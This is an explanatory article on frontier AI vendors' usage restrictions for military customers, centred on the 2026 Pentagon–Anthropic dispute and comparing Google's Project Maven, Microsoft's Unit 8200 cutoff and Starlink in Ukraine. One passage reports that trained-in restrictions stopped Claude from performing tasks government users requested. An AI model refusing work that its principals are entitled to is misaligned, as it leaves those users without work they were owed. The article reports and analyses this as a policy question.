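# Military usage restrictions on frontier AI: switching suppliers or excluding the vendor

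## Usage restrictions and the ways a military buyer can respond

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, forbid certain uses of them through usage restrictions. These rules appear in a contract or in a usage policy that customers accept. Many concern fraud, malware or the abuse of children, and governments do not object to them. Others affect military work, such as designing weapons or tracking people. A conflict arises when a country's law allows its armed forces to use a model in a way that the vendor forbids.

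In the United States, this conflict became public in February 2026. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred the company from its supply chain. Critics of the ban have relied on two arguments. The first is that a ban is unnecessary because a buyer who dislikes a vendor's terms can buy elsewhere. The second is that a ban frightens companies the government has not targeted, so that they either avoid military customers or give up limits they would otherwise have kept. Both arguments depend on conditions that can change over time.

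### Where a restriction can sit

The most familiar place to settle usage restrictions is the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its wording of late 2026, forbids customers to develop weapons or the software that aims and fires them, and to track people without their consent. It counts battlefield management as a form of tracking. Read literally, that would rule out much of what a defence ministry does. But the policy also allows Anthropic to sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic announced the first such exceptions in 2024, for foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company weighs in each case, including the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to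 Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. A government customer therefore negotiates its restrictions from the start and ends up with fewer than the public policy imposes.

How hard a military buyer has to negotiate over usage restrictions depends on how it buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, set out the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When a US agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point, and the agency must bargain for any broader rights. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency more room to negotiate but takes longer. "Other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules, contain whatever terms the two sides agree on.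 The Pentagon used these agreements in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

A contractual restriction does little to help a vendor stop a disputed use as it happens. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a contractor who objects to the government's actions must usually keep performing and seek money later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the vendor has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. The vendor may have a right to terminate, but that means withdrawing the technology altogether, and by then the disputed use has already happened.

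A developer can also train the restriction into the model, so that it refuses the task even if the contract permits it. Anthropic trains Claude on a long statement of values. *Claude's Constitution* says the content of that document directly shapes the model's behaviour, but concedes that the behaviour does not always match the ideals. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), trained-in restrictions stopped Claude more than once from performing tasks that government users had requested.

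Retraining can loosen such a limit. When Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for national security customers in 2025, it advertised that they "refuse less" when handling classified information. But only the developer can retrain a closed model, which troubled Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In a television interview covered in Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Michael objected to a company having "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", an objection that deleting a contract clause would not resolve.

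Finally, a vendor can restrict use through the conditions of deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement, reached as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates the "safety stack", which includes classifiers that monitor use, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside government staff. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, explained the cloud-only rule in a post quoted in The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*: "Autonomous systems require inference at the edge." This means that the trained model must run on hardware in the field. A weapon that must keep working without a data link has to carry its model on board, so a model that never leaves the data centre cannot control it.

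That reasoning covers the weapon itself but not the work that precedes a strike. Claude, too, ran on classified networks and not inside munitions, and Tillipman cites *Washington Post* reporting that it generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign. Deployment conditions have a clear advantage for the vendor because they act in real time. A classifier can block a request before the model answers it. A buyer who resents restrictions might therefore resent this kind the most, and Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, found it ironic that the Pentagon appeared to have accepted from OpenAI much of the private control it had objected to in Anthropic's case. Whether it really had depends on whether the vendor's discretion or the government's right to use the system prevails when the safety stack blocks a lawful use, and the published text does not settle this.

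### The "any lawful use" term

An "any lawful use" term, also worded "all lawful uses", lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the Pentagon's standard on 9 January 2026, when he signed the strategy memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The memo gave officials 180 days to add the wording to every Pentagon contract for AI services. It also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract wording. On that reading, a model's trained refusals and a vendor's classifiers would be as unacceptable to the Pentagon as restrictions written into a contract.

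An "any lawful use" term still limits how the military can use a model, but the law sets those limits instead of the vendor. For example, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that US agencies may lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can now combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's restriction prohibits using its model for this work, while an "any lawful use" term would allow it until Congress or the courts prohibit it.

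The dependence on the buyer is even greater for autonomous weapons. Rosen observed in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the main US rule on testing them, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy and not a statute. A vendor that relies on existing rules here is therefore relying partly on a document that its customer can rewrite. OpenAI says its contract ties the Pentagon to the directive as it stood when the parties signed. The excerpt it published cites the directive by date, which gives that reading some support, though Tillipman considered the excerpt inconclusive without the rest of the contract.

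Contract negotiations can add restrictions as well as remove them. OpenAI accepted an "all lawful purposes" term in February, and after a public backlash the parties added a sentence on 2 March under which the model "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. How much this adds is debatable, because the sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman warned that "intentionally" might exclude information about Americans collected incidentally during another task. Even a clause that only repeats the law has some value to the vendor, because OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach of its own contract, whereas it could hardly sue to defend other people's Fourth Amendment rights.

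### Switching, setting terms, excluding

A government that objects to a vendor's restriction can respond in three ways. It can substitute another supplier whose terms it accepts. It can make its own terms a condition of purchase for all vendors, as the January memo did; a vendor that declines loses only that government as a customer. Or it can exclude the vendor by ordering its removal from the government's own systems and from contractors' work for the government.

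Under US law, an agency can exclude a vendor on national security grounds by formally designating it a supply chain risk. Two statutes provide for this designation. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is narrow and applies only to defence. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review action under it. The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic. By the end of September 2026, one court had set aside the Section 3252 designation and another had upheld the FASCSA designation.

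Exclusion differs from a secondary boycott, which demands that third parties stop dealing with a company even in business unrelated to the government's contracts. The Hacker News reported that Hegseth made this wider demand on 27 February, telling everyone doing business with the US military to cease any "commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter that followed was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. For a company with many commercial customers, most revenue would fall under the wider demand but not the narrower one.

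A government might also compel a vendor to supply its product. Amodei reported that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force the safeguards' removal. He called this incompatible with the threat of designation, because designation would label the company a danger while use of the Act would imply that its product was essential. The two measures would at least have opposite effects, since the government would keep the product under compulsion, by overriding the vendor's terms, but give it up under exclusion.

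### Whether switching is enough

The argument for switching suppliers is that if another company will sell a comparable model on the buyer's terms, the buyer gets everything it asked for by moving, and excluding the original vendor only adds harm to that vendor. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, pointed out that the Pentagon could have terminated Anthropic's contract or reopened it to competition. In the statement refusing the Pentagon's demand, Amodei had already accepted this, calling the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative" and offering to help move the work to another provider. FASCSA also permits exclusion only where "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and switching suppliers is an obvious candidate.

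The argument works only if another supplier has a model that is good enough for the task and cleared to run on the network where the task is done, which for much military work is a classified one. The supplier must also accept the terms, and all of this must happen before the buyer needs the capability. Counting AI companies therefore overstates the buyer's choice. Four developers held Pentagon agreements from 2025, but according to Fortune (2026), Claude was the only model authorised in classified settings until about the time of the dispute.

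The January memo called for systems built from replaceable components, and for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. A buyer that had prepared in this way could drop a supplier with little disruption. Lockheed Martin seems to have been in that position already when the designation came. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models. The Pentagon itself could not switch as quickly, and President Trump allowed it six months to phase Claude out.

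The more suppliers a buyer can choose from, the more likely it is to find one willing to drop a restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier keeps a given restriction with probability 0.8 and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* suppliers drops it is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% with one supplier, 59% with four and 83% with eight. The number of suppliers can mislead, however, if their decisions are not independent.

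It is unrealistic to assume that suppliers decide independently. The same buyer makes the same demand of all of them, often in the same months. They also share commitments and a workforce. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier labs generally held the same red lines, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic. Such influences make suppliers hold out or give way together, so extra suppliers improve the buyer's chances less. Suppose that half the time an industry norm holds and nobody drops the restriction, and that the rest of the time each supplier keeps it with probability 0.6. A single supplier still keeps it 80% of the time, but the buyer's chance of finding one that drops it stays below 50% however many suppliers there are.

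A replacement supplier must also have a model that is good enough and cleared for the network. If only half of the suppliers willing to drop the restriction have one, the odds of finding a replacement fall again, even if suppliers' decisions are once more assumed to be independent.

| Suppliers | Independent decisions | Shared norm half the time | Independent, but only half of the willing are usable |
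|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 34% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% | 57% |

Competition encourages AI companies to accept the military's terms, because every refusal leaves more business for a company that accepts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in early March that he expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." Tillipman quotes the remark as a sign of the pressure on other companies' safeguards. If a buyer can count on one such company, it hardly matters how likely the others are to accept, as long as that company's model is good enough.

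Defenders of exclusion can respond, regardless of how many suppliers there are, that switching changes only what the Pentagon itself buys. Contractors could still use the restricted model to write software for a weapon or to design body armour. Michael raised this concern on television, complaining that a model with the wrong preferences would "pollute the supply chain". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a version of this argument, reasoning that the secretary could make a "clean break" and need not examine each contractor's uses one by one. The argument is strongest where a contractor's work depends on the model continuing to function during operations, and much weaker where a contractor uses the model to draft invoices.

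Pentagon officials held that no company should limit lawful military use at all. The statement accompanying the designation accused Anthropic of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command", and the chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, had written a week earlier that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say over operations. Tillipman argued from procurement practice that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that the government agrees to this whenever it buys on commercial terms. She considers a refusal an ordinary part of negotiation. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may decline to buy from a vendor whose terms it dislikes, but they disagree about whether it may go further.

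### When exclusion frightens other companies

Many of the designation's critics predicted a chilling effect, in which companies that the government had not punished would change their conduct for fear of the same treatment. Rosen expected damage to partnerships across the defence sector. Tillipman argued that if hard bargaining can end in a designation, companies have strong incentives to accept whatever terms the government proposes, including terms that serve the government badly. After the appeals court ruled, the industry association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of new uncertainty for commercial technology firms that want national security work. Altman, whose company stood to gain from Anthropic's removal, called the designation an "extremely scary precedent".

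The prediction will come true only if a company fears losing more than it earns from government sales and expects the government to treat it the way it treated Anthropic.

As an illustration, a vendor might have a $200 million government contract and $20 billion of other revenue. If exclusion cost it 1% of that other revenue, the loss would equal the contract's whole value. A one-in-ten chance of losing 10% has the same expected cost, so exclusion can matter to the company even if it is not certain. Real contracts may be worth less than their headline figure. Anthropic's $200 million was a ceiling spread over two years, so if the $20 billion is annual revenue, the break-even loss falls to 0.5% or lower. Profit would be a better measure than revenue for both the contract and the other business, but the proportions would have to change a great deal to reverse the result.

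The company's response depends on how much it values its restriction. If the government only switches suppliers, refusing its terms costs this vendor $200 million. If refusal also brings exclusion and a 5% loss elsewhere, it costs $1.2 billion. A company that will never drop its restriction therefore has reason not to bid, while one less committed to its restriction has reason to drop it and sign. Because the same threat can drive some companies out of the market and lead others to accept the government's terms, the number of bidders could hold steady even if companies feared exclusion.

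Gains elsewhere may partly offset the vendor's loss. O'Brien and Toropin reported that, by the company's count, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the announcement, many of them in sympathy with the company's stand. New users of a consumer app don't necessarily bring revenue, and a company without a consumer product couldn't expect a similar gain. Still, a vendor that had watched the episode would probably have lowered its estimate of the damage somewhat.

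The expectation of equal treatment is harder to judge. The quarrel with Anthropic was unusually personal. Fortune reported that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", and a rival on better terms with the administration might conclude that the episode had little to do with its own position. But the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it deemed essential, not for the company's views on regulation. This suggests that any vendor with a similar restriction could be excluded too. Anthropic raised the same concern when it asked the court to reconsider. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's claim that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

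Not everyone would consider such an effect harmful. Rosen read the designation as an attempt to rewrite the terms on which frontier developers may deal with the government, and an official who thinks those terms were wrong to begin with would consider the policy a success if a vendor quietly dropped its restriction. Vendors leaving the military market would be harder for any side to welcome. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the designation would hurt the military's ability to acquire the best technology.

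A company that accepts an "any lawful use" term after a competitor's exclusion may fear the same treatment or may simply want the contract that has become available, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. The more suppliers accept the government's terms, the easier it is to switch and the less need there seems to be for exclusion. But if some of them accepted because they had seen Anthropic excluded, then exclusion helped create the alternatives that switching depends on.

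## Three earlier vendor refusals: Google, Microsoft and Starlink

Vendors limited military uses of their products before 2026, and in three well-documented cases the customer did not respond by excluding the vendor. In 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit. From 2022 SpaceX limited where and how Ukraine's forces could use Starlink, its satellite internet network. Fear of a supply chain ban cannot explain what other suppliers did in these cases, so the cases are a cleaner test of the argument for switching suppliers than the events after Anthropic's designation.

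None of the three refusals involved a frontier model. Google supplied image recognition software, and Microsoft sold mostly storage, with some AI services. Starlink is a satellite internet service, but it belongs in the comparison because Ukraine had no substitute for it.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its adoption of AI. The project started with footage from drones, which recorded more than analysts could watch. Google joined that September under an 18-month contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) credits the technology site Gizmodo with revealing the work in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees the contract was worth $9 million, but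 internal emails that reached the press put it at $15 million or more, with growth to $250 million a year expected.

Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. Many employees rejected the distinction, since software that finds a vehicle for an analyst can also find it for someone planning a strike. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also described Maven as a programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) attributed the decision to the company's hope of heading off a staff rebellion.

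Google did not switch anything off. It worked to the end of the contract, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find someone else. (The Associated Press (2018) put the end date in late 2019, but 18 months from September 2017 leads to March 2019, the date Greene gave.)

The written restriction came afterwards, on 7 June 2018, when Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The pledge might not have ruled out Maven itself, because one could describe the principal purpose of video analysis as watching.

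The Pentagon had plenty of potential replacements for Google. Image recognition was a mature field by 2018, and Google had already released TensorFlow, its toolkit for building such systems, for anyone to use. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a young defence company, had won work on Maven. That December, Business Insider reported that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, had taken over the part Google gave up. Microsoft had announced in October 2018 that it would sell AI and other advanced technology to the Pentagon. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, later traced Maven subcontracts to Microsoft and Amazon.

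The handover seems to have taken no longer than the nine months' notice. No public account describes a gap in the programme, although the reports do not establish how well the new suppliers' software performed at first. Google also made the transition easier by continuing to rent out computing power after it withdrew its specialist AI help. According to The Intercept, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff in early 2019 that another contractor would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

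The Pentagon did not punish Google. When Greene announced the decision, her division was also pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew from that competition in October 2018, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior military officer, did complain to senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Later that month, President Trump met Pichai and said Pichai was fully committed to the US military. In December 2022, four and a half years after Greene's announcement, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion.

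Google dropped its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, when it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which leaves far more to judgement than a list of prohibited uses.

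This happened a year before the Pentagon designated Anthropic, so Google cannot have acted out of fear of the same treatment. Competition is a more likely influence. In the last two months of 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to them through Palantir, and OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril. Google won one of the Pentagon's AI awards in 2025 and reached further military agreements in 2026, while Maven grew into the Maven Smart System that US forces use today. The staff protest and the pledge did not keep Google out of military AI permanently or noticeably slow Maven, the project that had provoked them.

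### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unlike Google, Microsoft enforced an existing rule against a customer that was using its service. The case concerned Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, which is comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to Berger's (2025) summary of the findings in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, the unit began storing calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure in 2022, after concluding that its own infrastructure could not hold an entire population's calls.

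By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The archive of calls accounted for up to 8,000 terabytes, according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner also published as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The two figures are compatible because the larger one covers military data in general.

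Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had trouble detecting a violation. After an earlier round of press reports, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the second inquiry relied on the company's own records, including accounts and emails, because Microsoft does not look at customers' content in such investigations. He thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain. Such a rule depends on someone outside the company noticing a breach, which took about three years in this case. Classifiers like those OpenAI runs for the Pentagon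 would not have the same limitation.

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, but it continued to sell the ministry software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation.

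Several companies could take over the work. Amazon and Google had held Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, since 2021, and Oracle ran a data centre in Jerusalem. But Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* said there was "no easy alternative" and estimated that transferring the data, adapting to a new platform and retraining staff could take months. Yet the unit apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and weeks before Microsoft acted. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires a steady 106 gigabits per second or so, so if the reports are right, the unit probably had a plan and a destination ready. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, and Microsoft's later report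 refers only to public reporting of such a plan.

It is also disputed whether the cutoff did any harm. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. A year later, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* described filings in a US criminal case that complicate this account. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of calls made during the attack of 7 October 2023. One of its representatives said Microsoft had blocked Israeli authorities from accessing the original files since September 2025. Both statements could be true if the backup contained copies but not originals, or if it left out some of the Shin Bet's material. The court had not ruled on whether the lack of access affected the evidence.

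The military moved one archive away from Microsoft in days, but moving a large share of the surrounding systems took something like half a year. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that, by industry estimates, defence units had shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months. Microsoft was left mainly with simple applications such as desktop software.

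Israel had prepared for a vendor refusal long before one came. A +972 investigation, republished as The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, drew on leaked finance ministry documents about the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract. According to the documents, Amazon and Google may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their own terms, and would face heavy financial penalties if they tried. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This permission comes close to an "any lawful use" term, five years before the Pentagon adopted one as its standard. The documents also indicate that officials worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push a supplier to cut Israel off.

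Amazon and Google reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these conditions. Google's 2018 principles, including the clause on surveillance, were still in force when it signed. Google disputes the account and says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. The Intercept had earlier reported that an "adjusted" set of policies applied instead. Israel's finance ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law, but would not discuss the terms.

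Israel does not appear to have retaliated against Microsoft beyond taking business elsewhere. Globes reported that the defence ministry, whose contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, wanted to continue with Microsoft on a smaller scale. The consequences were harsher inside the company, where the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers left after an internal investigation into whether the local office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Globes also reported that Microsoft had a motive besides principle, because data on European servers exposed it to European privacy law.

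Microsoft kept its ban on mass surveillance. In December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal to assess its human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). But Microsoft's final report in June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings and the ban unchanged and promised closer review of national security contracts before they are signed. If that review works, Microsoft will less often have to cut off a customer who already depends on it.

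Berger considered the risk to security agencies serious. If companies often cut them off, they may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Berger also asked whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme using its cloud should object to the same programme using Word or Excel. Still, Berger thought technology companies could provide a check on surveillance where courts tend to defer to the executive. The evidence from Israel suggests this check is weak, since the unit could apparently take its archive elsewhere.

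### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit, which communicate with small dishes on the ground. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, used Twitter to ask Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, for Starlink service. Within hours Musk replied that it was active in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces soon relied on it to coordinate units, direct artillery and fly drones.

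SpaceX restricted this use by technical means. It controls where the dishes work and can restrict particular kinds of use. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon, though she accepted its use for military communications.

Two incidents from September 2022 are in dispute. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally described Musk ordering engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had declined an emergency request to activate it because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, accepting that the Ukrainians had mistakenly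 believed they had coverage. In both accounts, Musk's decision stopped the drones from using Starlink to reach their targets.

The other incident concerns the Kherson region. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage there shut off in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory. Its sources said that dishes lost service, troops lost contact, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, the company withdrew a service in the middle of an operation, which is a more serious step than declining to extend it.

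No other network could do the same job. Older communications satellites orbit much higher, which adds delay, and they could not offer similar capacity through dishes that soldiers could easily carry. *Elon Musk's Unmatched Power in the Stars*, published by the New York Times in July 2023, reported that there were more than 4,500 Starlink satellites, over half of all active satellites, and more than 42,000 Starlink terminals in Ukraine. The nearest competitor was OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat. In April 2025, more than three years after the first Starlink dishes arrived, Reuters reported that fewer than 1,000 Eutelsat terminals were connecting users in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink.

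Ukraine was in no position to retaliate. Its officials protested, and Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to the president, blamed Musk's Crimea decision for later missile attacks by the ships that had escaped. But Ukraine kept using Starlink and asking for more dishes. In October 2022 CNN published details of a letter in which SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over funding for Starlink in Ukraine, at a cost of more than $120 million for the rest of that year and nearly $400 million for the following twelve months. Musk soon said SpaceX would continue to pay, but negotiations with the Pentagon went ahead.

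On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine but withheld the details for security reasons. According to the New York Times, the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and gave the Pentagon control over where in Ukraine they would work, so that Ukrainian forces could carry out sensitive missions without fear of interruption. These terminals were only about 1% of those in the country at the time. According to Isaacson's biography, SpaceX made a broader change in the same period by letting the US government decide how to use the equipment it bought through Starshield, a military version of the service.

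The power to restrict those terminals passed from SpaceX to the Pentagon, and Ukraine still did not set its own terms. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign an agreement on its minerals. Musk denied the report. Whether or not it was accurate, a government contract that protects users from a company's decisions can leave them exposed to that government's decisions.

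### What the number of rivals changed

A vendor's refusal disrupted the customer less when rival suppliers were available. The Pentagon replaced Google without visible interruption, and Unit 8200 appears to have moved its main archive before Microsoft cut it off. Ukraine had no comparable network available and had to work within SpaceX's limits during an offensive. Israel could move quickly because it already had contracts with Microsoft's competitors, under which they reportedly could not refuse service, and this helped it more than a wider choice of cloud companies without such contracts would have.

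Having many suppliers to choose from protects a customer, but it also makes a vendor's restriction less effective at preventing the use it forbids. Analysts went on using AI to study drone video after Google left, and Palestinians whose calls the Israeli military had recorded gained little if the recordings moved to another company's servers. SpaceX's limits, by contrast, did change what Ukraine's forces could do. A developer can keep its own products out of a certain kind of work on its own, but it needs its rivals to refuse as well if it wants to stop the work.

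The number of competitors had less to do with whether a restriction survived. Google and Microsoft both had several, yet Google eventually dropped its pledge while Microsoft kept its rule. Google's pledge may have cost more to keep, because it covered a growing domestic market that its competitors were entering, while Microsoft's rule cost it part of its business with one foreign ministry. This is a guess based on only two companies. Google could just as well have dropped its pledge because employees who had opposed military work left or because executives changed their minds.

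No government excluded the vendor in any of the three cases. Google's and Microsoft's customers had substitutes, and they moved their business but remained willing to buy other things from the same company. Starlink had no substitute. Excluding it would have deprived Ukraine of a network its forces relied on, and the Pentagon paid for more control instead. These outcomes support the view that a buyer doesn't need to exclude a vendor if it can switch suppliers, and would harm itself by doing so if it can't.

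A defender of exclusion could answer that Google was unusually considerate in how it refused. It gave nine months' notice, and its refusal affected only future work, while Microsoft disabled a running service and SpaceX, on Reuters' account, did so during a battle. An official who fears such an interruption has reason to remove a vendor before the armed forces come to depend on it. But a buyer can also guard against interruptions by keeping a second supplier connected and ready.

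## Claude as the only frontier model on classified networks

The Pentagon had no second frontier model ready on its classified networks when its dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis in February 2026. It had agreements with four developers, though, and its staff could use several models for unclassified work.

### How Claude got there first

Anthropic reached military users through companies that already worked with them. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amazon supplied cloud infrastructure. The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, again through partners' platforms. By July 2025, Anthropic was advertising Claude's place in "mission workflows on classified networks".

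Anthropic's partners agreed to a special usage policy for Claude in Pentagon work. By January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon apparently did not consider these limits a security problem at the time. While they were in force, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

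Anthropic led this market partly because its competitors' own restrictions had kept them out for part of the period. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until early 2024, and Google did not drop its pledge against developing AI for weapons until February 2025.

### Four agreements and one working model

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not say which missions they would support. More detail came out in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The outlet had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and many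 were heavily redacted.

The four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They would also advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its operations. The shared contract language listed "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in war at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. But "autonomous systems" could include unarmed drones, and Anthropic objected only to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

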